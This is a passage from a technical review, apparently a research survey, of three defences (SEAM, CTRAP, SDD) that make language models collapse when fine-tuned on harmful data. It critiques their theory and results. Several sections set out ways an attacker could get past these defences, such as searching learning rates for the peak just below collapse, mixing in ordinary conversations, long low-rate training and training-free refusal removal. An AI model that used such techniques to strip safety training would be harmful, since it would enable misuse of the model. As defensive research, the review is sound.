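These results include two different effects, which seem to come from different parts of the loss. A weak attack fails to restore harmful behavior, and a strong one destroys the model. Wang and colleagues present the two effects as a single dilemma for the attacker.

One test varied $\beta$, the weight of the self-destructive term. At a hundredth of the default, the model still resisted the weaker attack, at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, with a harmfulness score of 3.3% and a zero-shot score of 48.7%. The stronger attack, at $1 \times 10^{-4}$, succeeded completely, with a harmfulness score of 67.5% and a zero-shot score of 47.3%. So the unlearning and refusal terms were probably enough to stop the weaker attack, with the opposed gradients only adding damage, but stopping the stronger attack required the opposed gradients. Any $\beta$ from 0.001 to 1 gave about the same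 protection, but the highest value lowered the zero-shot score before any attack to 46.1%.

Under a weak attack, a SEAM model thus loses some general ability but does not learn the harmful task. The defense may fail if the attacker trains for more than 250 steps.

The SEAM model also resisted attacks that mix harmful and ordinary data, and it did so without collapsing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on data that was between 1% and 20% harmful, using a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. At 20%, the harmfulness score was 9.5% for the SEAM model and 76.6% for the undefended model. The SEAM model's zero-shot score was unchanged at 50.8%.

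In the two-weight example, suppose the harmful gradient is (2, 1), the benign gradient is (−2, 1), and 20% of the data is harmful. The combined gradient is then (−1.2, 1), and a step against it lowers the benign loss by 0.34 and raises the harmful loss by 0.14. Because most of the data is benign and the two gradients are opposed, training on the mixture pushes the model away from harmful behavior.

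But with equal shares, the combined gradient is (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses by 0.1. The attacker progresses on harmful data a fifth as fast and loses no general ability. A direction that lowers both losses exists unless the two gradients are exactly opposite. The tests of mixed data stopped at 20%, so they didn't cover more even mixtures.

### Ordinary use and fine-tuning

SEAM did little harm to Llama-2-7B in normal use. The zero-shot score fell by 0.8 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 73.2% to 71.5%, on school science questions. The model also learned ordinary tasks about as well as before:

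| Accuracy after fine-tuning | Undefended | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news articles | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following instructions (AlpacaEval) | 40.4% | 43.7% |

In further tests with exam questions, the SEAM model did slightly worse than the undefended one after fine-tuning on mathematics and logic, and slightly better after fine-tuning on medicine or on law and politics. The papers on MLAC, TAR and SOPHON provide less evidence that their defended models can still learn benign tasks.

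None of these tasks looks much like harmful data, though. A company that trains a model to answer questions about drug safety or computer security would be more likely to trigger a collapse by accident.

Wang and colleagues tested a case like this with 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers. After fine-tuning on them, the SEAM model wrongly refused 8% of safe prompts in a separate test, down from 16%. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, while the undefended model's rate fell from 100% to 90%. The SEAM model's zero-shot score rose slightly, to 52.4%.

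The result is encouraging, but this test used LoRA. In the tests described below, LoRA did not make a SEAM model collapse even when all the data were harmful. It is therefore still unknown whether a customer who trains all the weights on sensitive material would be equally safe.

### New kinds of harm and other models

Wang and colleagues tested whether protection carries over to harms that the defender did not train on by training SEAM on seven of the BeaverTails categories and attacking with the other seven. At learning rates of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and above, harmfulness stayed at 1.5% or less, while the undefended model reached more than 77%. The protection therefore carried over to new topics, although the collapse was weaker than before, with a zero-shot score of 33.7% at $1 \times 10^{-4}$. All the topics came from one dataset with one style of question, so the test provides less evidence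 about very different kinds of harmful data, such as computer code.

Wang and colleagues also protected four newer models, choosing a separate defensive-training learning rate for each. Scores are again in percent. The undefended models all reached harmfulness scores between 74% and 80% under the two attacks shown.

| Model | Zero-shot, undefended | Zero-shot, SEAM | SEAM after $5 \times 10^{-5}$: harmfulness / zero-shot | SEAM after $1 \times 10^{-4}$: harmfulness / zero-shot |
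|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.1 | 59.3 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 52.5 / 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.9 | 63.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 | 0.1 / 22.4 |
| Llama-3-3B | 54.8 | 51.0 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 17.5 / 40.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61.5 | 55.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 16.0 / 26.6 |

SEAM lowers accuracy more on some of these models than on Llama-2-7B. Before any attack, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 55.2%, losing about a sixth of its margin over random guessing. Developers may not accept such a loss in a model that has to compete with others. SEAM also made these models safer before any attack, with Llama-3-8B's harmfulness score falling from 30.7% to 6.7%.

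Three results also count as successful attacks by Wang and colleagues' own rule (harmfulness above 10%, zero-shot score above 30%). Llama-3-3B met both conditions at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$, and Llama-3-8B at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. In the test with unseen categories, Llama-2-7B met them at the lowest learning rate, with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a zero-shot score of 49.7%. All three models were still far less harmful with SEAM than the undefended models, but these results contradict the claim that an attacker can't succeed.

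Llama-3-3B's harmfulness stayed between 6% and 8% at the lower learning rates, rose to 17.5% at $1 \times 10^{-4}$, and was zero at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, where the model had collapsed. Harmfulness may therefore peak at a learning rate slightly below the one that causes collapse. A test of five widely spaced learning rates could easily miss that peak, and an attacker with the weights can search for it by trying as many learning rates as they like.

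### When gibberish counts as harmful

Qwen2.5-3B has the highest harmfulness score in the table, 52.5% at a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-4}$, probably because the classifier marked nonsense as harmful. The model's zero-shot score was 25.7%, which means it could no longer answer simple questions. Wang and colleagues note that the classifier tends to rely on words of agreement such as "yes" and "sure", and a broken model can produce those by accident. Llama-3-8B's score of 16.0% at the same learning rate probably has the same cause.

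GPT-4o also rated the answers of the attacked Llama-2-7B, as a check on the classifier. Its ratings never exceeded 2% for the SEAM model but reached 77% for the undefended one. This confirms the main result, but the original classifier had also given that SEAM model low scores, at most 5.5%. The paper reports no GPT-4o ratings for Qwen2.5-3B, where the two judges might have disagreed. The claim that Qwen's answers are useless therefore depends on the zero-shot score.

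### Stress tests

Wang and colleagues also tried eleven attacks meant to get around the defence on Llama-2-7B, varying the amount of data, the optimizer and the kind of fine-tuning. None met their definition of success. LoRA left harmfulness between 5% and 9% and the zero-shot score between 43% and 49%, so it neither broke the defence nor triggered a collapse, but they tested it with only one adapter size and two learning rates.

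Adding random noise to the attacker's gradients made little difference. Freezing the middle layers reduced the damage but did not make the model harmful. An attack designed to undo the opposition between the gradients also failed, though it was tested at only one strength.

Other attacks came closer to defeating SEAM. When the attacker also trained on ordinary data to preserve the model's abilities, harmfulness rose steadily with the weight on those data, from 3.1% to 9.4% at the highest weight tested. Training for longer at very low learning rates brought harmfulness to 9.9% with a zero-shot score of 39.2% in one run, while a run four times as long ended in collapse. Wang and colleagues report no scores between those two points. The attack with 20% harmful data had ended at 9.5%. All three attacks count as successes for the defence, but their highest reported harmfulness scores were just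 below the 10% cut-off, and the tests covered narrow ranges of settings.

SEAM gives little protection against methods that remove refusals without training. Wang and colleagues found this themselves, and Kuo and colleagues confirmed it on other models.

### Trying to repair a collapsed model

An attacker might try to repair the model after it collapses. Wang and colleagues took a copy of Llama-2-7B that had collapsed to a zero-shot score of 24.5% and trained it for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples. Ordinary data raised the score to 25.5%, harmful data to 24.9%, and an equal mixture to 25.8%. Harmfulness stayed at about zero. The researchers suggest that a full repair might take as many resources as training a new model.

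They tried only one learning rate for the repair, but its failure is still striking because it involved far more training than the attack that caused the damage. This failure matters less for open weights, because an attacker who has downloaded the model can keep a clean copy and, after a collapse, start again with a gentler attack.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SEAM needs a set of ordinary data and that they don't know which data would produce the strongest collapse, although replacing Alpaca with mathematics problems gave similar results. They did not study attacks that pursue one specific harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, leaving this to future work. They also lacked the computing resources to test very large models, and the largest they protected had eight billion parameters.

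## CTRAP: training the model to repeat one token after a harmful update

CTRAP, short for Collapse Trap, trains a model to repeat the word "error" after a harmful update, whatever the user types. SEAM also makes harmful training damage the model, but it doesn't specify what the damaged model should output. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented CTRAP at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They designed it for fine-tuning services, where the provider runs the training.

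### The argument against selective unlearning

Yi and colleagues begin with unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. They tested two unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B. These were RepNoise, the noise-based defence from the SEAM comparison, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model away from harmful answers and adjusts how strongly it does so during training. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 harmful examples and tested them on 500 new harmful questions.

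Both defences helped at first. The protected models started with a higher loss on harmful answers and gave fewer of them. But their loss fell about as fast as the undefended model's, and after about 400 steps they were nearly as harmful.

Yi and colleagues attribute the weakness of unlearning to what they call general adaptability. An unlearned model can still understand language, reason and learn from examples, and an attacker can use those abilities for the harmful task without recovering the deleted knowledge. The researchers conclude that a defence should destroy these general abilities, but only when someone trains the model on harmful data.

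The experiment shows that the models relearn quickly, but not why. Perhaps unlearning had only hidden the knowledge, and fine-tuning exposed it again. The argument from general ability is convincing for questions that need little special knowledge, such as two of the published examples, which ask for the worst curse words in the United States and the best place to break the speed limit. It is weaker for tasks that depend on rare facts, because a model that had truly lost those facts could hardly work them out from a few hundred examples.

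### A loss for saying "error"

The collapse loss is the usual cross-entropy with the same correct answer at every position. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ from a dataset $D$ of ordinary dialogue, it is

$$\ell_C(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ln p_\theta(e \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $e$ is the fixed token, $|y|$ is the length of the reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before position $t$. A low loss means collapse. The loss is zero if the model gives "error" a probability of 100% at every position, and about 2.3 if it gives it 10%.

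This loss has a finite target, so it does not diverge like a maximized cross-entropy. It pushes the attacked model towards zero entropy, whereas TAR's target is maximum entropy. If a model reached either target, its predictions would not depend on the context.

Yi and colleagues argue that training towards this target inevitably destroys the model's understanding of language. The formula doesn't guarantee that, because a model could lower the loss by adding the same large amount to the logit of "error" in every context. Suppose it had given two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and "error" now gets 99%. The two words then have 0.6% and 0.4%, the same ratio as before. Anyone who controls how the model generates text could block the token "error" and recover the original 60% and 40%.

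It is unclear whether real CTRAP models collapse in this shallow way, because the paper doesn't test them with the repeated token forbidden or evaluate them on a general benchmark after an attack.

### Setting the trap

Yi and colleagues install the trap while they teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Each update involves three steps:

1. They compute the harmful gradient $g_h$ on a batch of harmful questions and answers.
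2. They take one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, to the weights $\theta' = \theta - \alpha g_h$.
3. They measure the collapse loss at $\theta'$ on ordinary dialogue.

The full objective adds this collapse loss to the ordinary training loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\, \ell_C\big(\theta - \alpha g_h;\, D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1 by default. The alignment data $D_{\text{align}}$ consist of 5,000 refusals of harmful requests and 5,000 helpful conversations from the UltraChat dataset, and the same conversations serve as $D_{\text{general}}$. A separate set of 5,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs provides the harmful gradient.

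*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had already used a single simulated step, but as a form of blocked learning. It penalizes the drop in harmful loss that the step produces, so that the attacker learns slowly. CTRAP instead lets the harmful loss drop and trains the model to collapse after the step. Tiansheng Huang worked on both methods.

### The trap as a coupling of gradients

A first-order expansion shows what the trap term does to the model. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the collapse loss at the current weights. For a small simulated step,

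$$\ell_C(\theta - \alpha g_h) \approx \ell_C(\theta) - \alpha\, g_h \cdot g_c$$

Training can lower the right-hand side by making the dot product large and positive. The attacker moves the weights along $-g_h$, while moving them along $-g_c$ would collapse the model most quickly. When the dot product is positive, the attacker's step also moves the model towards collapse. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a harmful gradient of (2, 1) and a collapse gradient of (1, 2), one harmful step lowers the collapse loss by about 0.4.

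CTRAP is therefore also a form of gradient coupling. SEAM makes the harmful gradient oppose the benign one, while CTRAP aligns it with the gradient of a chosen kind of failure. The dot product is unbounded, unlike SEAM's cosine, but this is harmless because the actual loss can't fall below zero, so the approximation stops holding before the objective diverges.

To increase the dot product, training must follow its gradient, which by the product rule is $H_c\, g_h + H_h\, g_c$, as with SEAM. Here $H_c$ and $H_h$ are the Hessians of the collapse loss and the harmful loss. The first term turns the collapse gradient towards the harmful gradient, and the second turns the harmful gradient towards the collapse gradient. Booster ignores the second derivatives from the simulated step, which leaves three gradient computations per update. CTRAP also needs three, so it probably uses the same shortcut,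 in which case it keeps only $H_c\, g_h$.

In Nichol and colleagues' analysis of MAML, the same shortcut keeps exactly half of the effect, because both losses come from the same task, which makes the two parts of the effect equal on average. CTRAP's losses come from different tasks, harmful answers and repeated errors, so the part it keeps could be more or less than half.

The extra gradients make training slower. It took 8.2 hours instead of 2.9 and 42.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 35.8.

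### Why the released model still works

The expansion shows that training can also lower the trap term by reducing $\ell_C(\theta)$ itself. A model that already outputs "error" for every prompt would minimize the term.

The alignment loss keeps the model from being broken before any harmful update. It trains the released weights $\theta$ to give the real reply, while the trap term trains the weights $\theta'$, one harmful step away, to output "error" on the same conversations. An always-broken model would have a very large alignment loss, and that loss counts ten times as much as the trap term, so the best solution is a model that works at $\theta$ and fails at $\theta'$.

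This balance still leaves some pull towards "error". Suppose the model could not separate the two sets of weights at all, and gave "error" a probability $q$ in every context. Its ordinary loss would rise by $-\ln(1-q)$ and the trap term would be $-\lambda \ln q$. Their sum is smallest at

$$q = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is 9% for $\lambda = 0.1$, with a collapse loss of 2.4. Such a model would look normal if it always chose the most probable token. If it sampled tokens at random, it would say "error" about once every eleven tokens.

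A real model can do better by separating the two sets of weights, but a chart in the paper suggests that some of this pull remains. The chart plots the collapse loss during fine-tuning on axes that stop at about 2.5. If the curves show the loss as defined, the released model already gives "error" a typical probability of at least 8% in ordinary dialogue. A model that guessed evenly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary would have a collapse loss of 10.4, and a working model's should normally be higher. Yi and colleagues don't discuss this, and they report no general benchmark for the model before fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues report one for their CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B, another open model, which scored 0.574 on general questions before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

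### Which way the collapse loss moves

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote in the preprint that the collapse loss in the same chart "sharply increases" when an attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful data, and they took this as a sign that the trap had worked. But by their own definition, a rising collapse loss would mean that the model was moving away from collapse.

The conference version corrects this. Its chart plots the loss on harmful answers and the collapse loss, both measured on held-out data, over 500 steps of fine-tuning. Both losses fall when the fine-tuning data are harmful, fall more slowly when the data are mixed, and stay level when the data are benign. This agrees with the formula. One sentence in the appendix still describes CTRAP as optimizing for a high collapse loss after the simulated step, which looks like a leftover from the earlier version.

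The collapse was also incomplete. Neither curve falls much below 1.0 on harmful data, so after 500 steps "error" had a typical probability of no more than about 37%. That can still ruin an answer. In one published sample, the attacked model wrote "There are no" and then repeated "error" until the end of its reply.

### Results on harmful data

Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on Gemma2-9B, Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B. The attacker supplied 100 to 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails, which the defender had not used. The provider trained each model on them with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The undefended model had ordinary refusal training. The paper also compared CTRAP with NPO, RepNoise, Booster and Vaccine. Vaccine trains a model to refuse while its internal representations are slightly perturbed.

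They used two harmfulness scores, each the percentage of answers to 1,000 test questions that were rated harmful. One comes from a classifier that is given both the question and the answer. This classifier sometimes counts an answer as safe only if it explicitly refuses, so it can rate nonsense as harmful. The other score is therefore based on the answer alone. The table shows the results for Gemma2-9B.

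| Defence | 100 examples | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 500, answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| Vaccine | 4.3 | 19.4 | 36.9 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 46.2 |
| Booster | 4.0 | 16.4 | 47.1 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 56.2 |
| RepNoise | 10.0 | 21.2 | 39.7 | 52.6 | 62.6 | 53.1 |
| NPO | 1.2 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 50.1 | 61.0 | 50.0 |
| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 7.1 |

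NPO did better with 100 examples, but from 200 upwards no other defence came close to CTRAP.

In another set of tests, the attacker hid harmful examples in training data for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the undefended Gemma's harmfulness score rose from 4.7% to 28.4%. With Booster, the best alternative on average, the score rose from 2.2% to 19.4%, and with CTRAP it stayed between 1.3% and 3.3%.

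Averaged over the five dataset sizes or the five mixtures, the scores on all three models were as follows:

| Model and attack | Undefended | Best other defence | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, all harmful | 39.4 | 32.0 (NPO) | 5.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, mixed | 16.2 | 10.2 (Booster) | 2.1 |
| Llama2-7B, all harmful | 34.2 | 20.7 (NPO) | 10.4 |
| Llama2-7B, mixed | 22.7 | 3.1 (Booster) | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, all harmful | 22.4 | 15.5 (Vaccine) | 1.5 |
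| Qwen2-7B, mixed | 15.4 | 2.7 (Booster) | 1.3 |

CTRAP clearly helps, though less on Llama2-7B. It scored 2.2% on that model with 100 harmful examples, so it must have averaged about 12.5% across the four larger attacks. When only the answers were judged, CTRAP's averages in the six rows ranged from 0.7% to 6.9%.

These scores show that the attacks mostly failed, but not that the models collapsed, since some may still have been refusing. Whether a model collapsed or refused matters most for those trained on the mixtures. Yi and colleagues do not report how well those models labelled film reviews afterwards, so it is unclear how useful the model would be to a customer whose data included some harmful examples.

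### Unfamiliar and harmless-looking data

The trap also worked on harmful data from a different source. With 100 examples from the dataset that Qi and colleagues used to break aligned models, the undefended models scored between 9.4% and 21.8%, while the CTRAP models scored between 1.5% and 3.1%.

Another attack used 100 harmless-looking instructions and answers that other researchers had selected because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. CTRAP kept harmfulness to 1.0% to 2.6%, compared with 4.8% to 7.3% without it. Yi and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but its inventors designed it to weaken ordinary safety training, not to evade a collapse trap.

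They explain both results by comparing gradients. The BeaverTails gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the gradient from the unfamiliar harmful data, 0.40 with the gradient from the harmless-looking examples, and only 0.01 with the gradient from ordinary film reviews. This fits the first-order picture, in which a customer's data trigger the trap to the extent that their gradient aligns with the harmful one.

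The cosine of 0.40 also suggests that an honest customer could trigger the collapse by accident. The paper reports how harmful the models trained on those examples were, but not whether they were still useful.

### Benign fine-tuning

To test the effect on honest customers, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 500 examples of three ordinary tasks. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, first without CTRAP and then with it.

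| Task | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling film reviews | 92.7 / 92.3 | 92.4 / 94.5 | 94.0 / 94.2 |
| Sorting news articles | 85.9 / 85.9 | 84.2 / 82.4 | 86.6 / 86.5 |
| School mathematics | 10.9 / 10.8 | 60.5 / 57.5 | 50.7 / 53.8 |

The average for mathematics is 40.7% with or without CTRAP, because Qwen2's loss of three points offsets Gemma2's gain. NPO and Booster did somewhat better, at 44.5% and 43.7%. CTRAP thus does little harm on these tasks. But two of them require only a short label, so a model could do well on them even if its longer replies had become worse.

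### Sensitivity to the settings

The defence depends heavily on the size of the simulated step, $\alpha$, and the weight of the trap, $\lambda$. Yi and colleagues varied each on Llama2-7B while keeping the other at 0.1, and attacked the model with 100 harmful examples. The table gives the harmfulness score in percent.

| Value | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varying $\alpha$ | 12.2 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
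| Varying $\lambda$ | 6.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 12.2 |

Accuracy on film reviews stayed between 91.3% and 92.9%. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size simulates the attack poorly, and that too large a weight interferes with the refusal training.

The default value is best in both rows, and even halving either setting makes the model at least three times as harmful. If the defaults were chosen using this test, the 2.2% makes the method look somewhat better than it is. But the same values also worked on the other two models and in the larger attacks, so the method does not seem to need new settings for each model.

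### One simulated step and a long attack

CTRAP's training simulates one harmful step, while the largest attacks in these tests lasted 1,000 steps. An early step of AdamW, the optimizer used here, moves each trainable parameter by about the learning rate, $10^{-5}$. If LoRA adds 16.8 million trainable parameters, that step has a total length of about 0.04. With a harmful gradient of length 1, the simulated step has a length of 0.1, roughly that of two or three real steps. An attack of 1,000 real steps could move the model up to 400 times as far as the simulated step, and the first-order expansion is not reliable over such distances. Nichol and colleagues likewise warn that their own expansion holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small.

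Within the tested range, the trap worked for far more than one step, since the collapse loss fell during 500 steps of harmful training. The low learning rate probably helped by keeping the model close to the weights where Yi and colleagues had set the trap.

On Gemma2-9B, CTRAP became less effective in the longest attacks. Each attack ran for 20 epochs with a batch size of 10, so 100 examples took 200 steps and 500 took 1,000. Harmfulness stayed at about 2.5% up to 600 steps, then rose to 7.2% after 800 and 11.3% after 1,000. Judged on the answers alone, it rose from 0.5% to 7.1%, so the increase is not just nonsense that the classifier mistook for harm. Yi and colleagues say that the degradation intensifies as harmful training continues. If so, the longest attacks should have produced the least harmful models. The longer attacks also used more varied data, so the number of steps may not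 be the only cause.

One possible reason is that harmful training makes the word "error" less likely. The attacker's answers do not contain it, so whenever the model gives it a probability $p_e$, the gradient for its logit is $p_e$ and the next step lowers the logit. This gradient grows as the model collapses, so the attacker's data counteract the collapse more strongly, at least on similar questions. An attacker could strengthen this effect by adding ordinary conversations, which would train the model to give real replies in the contexts where the trap operates. The mixed attacks did not test this, because they added film reviews with one-word labels rather than conversations.

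Research on other training problems gives more reason to doubt that simulating one step is enough. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) compared learning rates chosen to reduce the loss one step ahead with those that work best over a whole training run. The two differed greatly when the gradients were noisy and the loss curved much more steeply in some directions than in others, which is usual for neural networks. CTRAP optimizes a different quantity, but it also uses one step to represent many. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), whose defence *Antibody* also simulates a harmful step, warn that any protection fixed before fine-tuning may fail against many steps or large learning rates.

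When Zloczower and colleagues attacked the CTRAP version of Zephyr-7B for 3,375 steps at ten times the learning rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a developer who releases the weights, a fine-tuning service can limit both the number of steps and the learning rate.

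## SDD: training on fluent but irrelevant answers

SEAM and CTRAP both need loss terms built from gradients. Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) uses only ordinary supervised training and relies on the training data to set up the collapse. In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model asked how to cyberbully a child might reply with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. An attacker has to undo this training to get real answers, and the researchers expect that to ruin the model's ability to follow any instruction.

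SDD relies on a looser idea of safety than usual. Chen and colleagues argue that a model doesn't have to refuse a harmful request as long as it gives no harmful answer, and a model that can no longer follow instructions meets that standard.

### Building the data

The training set has 8,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails, spread evenly over its 14 categories. Chen and colleagues pair each request with a random answer from Alpaca or from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions and answers. They discard the answers' original questions.

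A random answer could occasionally be relevant, for example if a request about bombs were paired with a text on chemical synthesis. The researchers therefore use the model SentenceBERT to turn each request and its answer into vectors that reflect their meaning. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is above a threshold, they draw another answer.

The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the unrelated answers, with no separate term to preserve normal behavior. The answers are well written, so training on them should keep the model fluent. A developer can add this stage after pretraining, after instruction tuning or after reinforcement learning. Training takes 500 steps of 24 examples each, so the model sees each pair about one and a half times.

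The learning rate is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the optimizer was Adam or a similar optimizer, 500 steps would move a weight by at most roughly 0.00025. A change that small seems unlikely to reliably ruin a model that an attacker then trains much harder.

### The theory of why attacks succeed

Chen and colleagues criticize earlier defences for resting on observation rather than theory, and they offer two theorems. Both treat the language model as a simple classifier that adds up features of its input. Reliable features always point to the right answer. Unreliable ones may stop doing so on new data, where each has a probability $p$ of pointing to a random class instead. A model with $n_v$ reliable and $n_s$ unreliable features then has accuracy

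$$F_p\left(\frac{n_v + (1-p)\,n_s}{\sqrt{n_s}}\right)$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. The theorems need three assumptions. The noise in each feature is small, the features are perpendicular to one another, and the fine-tuned model is a weighted average of the original model and a model that is nearly ideal for the new data:

$$\tilde f = \lambda \bar f + (1-\lambda) f^*$$

The third assumption is the boldest, since nothing guarantees that fine-tuning a large network moves it along a straight line towards such a model.

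The first theorem is meant to explain why malicious fine-tuning works. It gives an upper limit on how much accuracy at safe behavior can change. Chen and colleagues argue that this limit is probably negative, because a model suited to harmful data has many features that are unreliable for safety. The theorem doesn't prove this. Unless $p$ is 1, unreliable features still carry some information, and enough of them can raise accuracy again.

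The second theorem applies the same formula to general tasks and states that malicious fine-tuning makes the model worse at them for some numbers of features. The published proof ends with an inequality that can never hold, because it requires a sum of non-negative terms to be smaller than a part of itself. The theorem is still true, because it requires only one case where the model gets worse, and such a case is easy to find.

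In a two-class example with $p = 1$, unreliable features are pure noise. The original model has 4 reliable and 4 unreliable features, which gives $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$ and an accuracy of 97.7%. The attacker's ideal model has 1 reliable and 96 unreliable features, none shared with the original. An equal average of the two models has 5 reliable and 100 unreliable features, which gives $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$ and an accuracy of 69.1%.

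The damage depends on the averaging weight. In this example, with $\lambda = 0.9$, the original model's features dominate and accuracy stays at 97.7%. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that the result for equal weights is an upper limit for all values of $\lambda$. An attack that changes the model only slightly may not harm its abilities.

A bigger problem is that neither theorem involves irrelevant answers. The second assumes only that the original model is good at general tasks and that the attacker's model is worse, which is also true of undefended models. If it explained why SDD models collapse, undefended models should collapse too, but the undefended Llama-2-7B did not collapse in the SEAM tests.

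### From irrelevant answers to collapse

The link to SDD comes from a separate argument about probabilities. Let $y_c$ be the harmful answer in the attacker's data and $y_o$ the unrelated answer that the defended model would give. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as maximizing

$$\frac{\pi_*(y_c)/\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_*(y_c)/\pi_\theta(y_c) + \pi_*(y_o)/\pi_\theta(y_o)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_*$ those of an ideal model for the attacker. They conclude that $\pi_*(y_o)$ will fall. But $\pi_*$ is fixed, and only $\pi_\theta$ can change. The expression also grows when $\pi_\theta(y_c)$ shrinks, so taken literally, the attacker would be making the harmful answer less likely.

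The conclusion they need has a simpler justification. The probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to 1, so if the harmful answer becomes much more likely, the unrelated answer that used to dominate must become less likely.

This still doesn't establish general collapse. Suppose the defended model gives instructions for making coffee when asked how to kill someone. The attack makes it less likely to give that answer to that question. Chen and colleagues infer that the model will get worse at giving good answers in general, including to someone who actually wants coffee. That could happen, because the same weights serve both requests. But the attacker's data also teach the model to answer the question it was asked, so the attack could just as well make it better at following instructions.

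SEAM trains the harmful and benign gradients to oppose each other, whereas SDD relies on the data to produce a similar effect, and Chen and colleagues don't measure whether it does. The theory shows that fine-tuning can lower general accuracy in a simplified classifier. Only the experiments support the claim that irrelevant answers make this happen in a language model.

### Harmfulness after an attack

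The main tests used the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. Meta had also trained the chat version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. The harmfulness score is an average rating from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst rating. The table shows results before the attack and after training on 100 examples, and includes the best of the other defences for each model. SimPO is a general method for training on preferences, and T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that perturbs only some layers.

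| Model and defence | Score before | Score after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, undefended | 1.06 | 4.54 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Chat, SimPO | 1.01 | 3.02 | 0% | 34.2% |
| Chat, SDD | 2.14 | 1.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Pretrained, undefended | 3.17 | 3.38 | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Pretrained, T-Vaccine | 2.43 | 3.23 | 16.6% | 26.7% |
| Pretrained, SDD | 2.39 | 2.97 | 15.1% | 18.1% |

SDD's result on the chat model is excellent. On the pretrained model, SDD still did best, but its score rose by 0.58 during the attack. Chen and colleagues also point out that some answers may be harmful even when the rate is zero, because the rate counts only the most harmful ones.

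Before any attack, SDD doubled the chat model's harmfulness score. Part of the increase may come from the rating scale, since an irrelevant answer is not a refusal and may not get the best rating. SDD may also have weakened the refusals Meta had trained into the model.

Chen and colleagues report that the defence also worked on two other models, Phi-2 and GLM-3, and that it still worked when the attacker used 20 times as much data. But in later tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found SDD models about as harmful as undefended ones after malicious attacks, and Zloczower and colleagues found that SDD and other defences weakened under longer training.

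### Did the models collapse?

Chen and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. For benign fine-tuning, they used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Each table cell shows percent accuracy on MMLU, then OpenBookQA.

| State of the model | Pretrained | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.9 / 31.4 | 46.4 / 33.4 |
| SDD | 45.8 / 31.8 | 47.0 / 33.0 |
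| SDD after benign fine-tuning | 45.9 / 32.6 | 49.1 / 35.0 |
| SDD after malicious fine-tuning | 25.8 / 13.4 | 29.3 / 13.8 |

Malicious fine-tuning brought MMLU scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. OpenBookQA scores fell below that level, presumably because a broken model favors certain answers, such as short ones, whatever the question.

But the table doesn't include results for an undefended model after malicious fine-tuning, so too high a learning rate could explain the drop just as well as SDD. Results from Wang and colleagues make it plausible that an undefended model would not have collapsed, but Wang and colleagues used different data and settings. So the central claim, that SDD causes the collapse, is still unproven.

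The published examples also suggest that collapse only partly explains SDD's effect. After the attack, the model could not complete harder tasks, such as explaining how to hack into a computer. It also still gave irrelevant answers to simple harmful requests, such as how to kill someone. In those simple cases the attack had failed to teach the new behavior, which is closer to blocked learning than to collapse.

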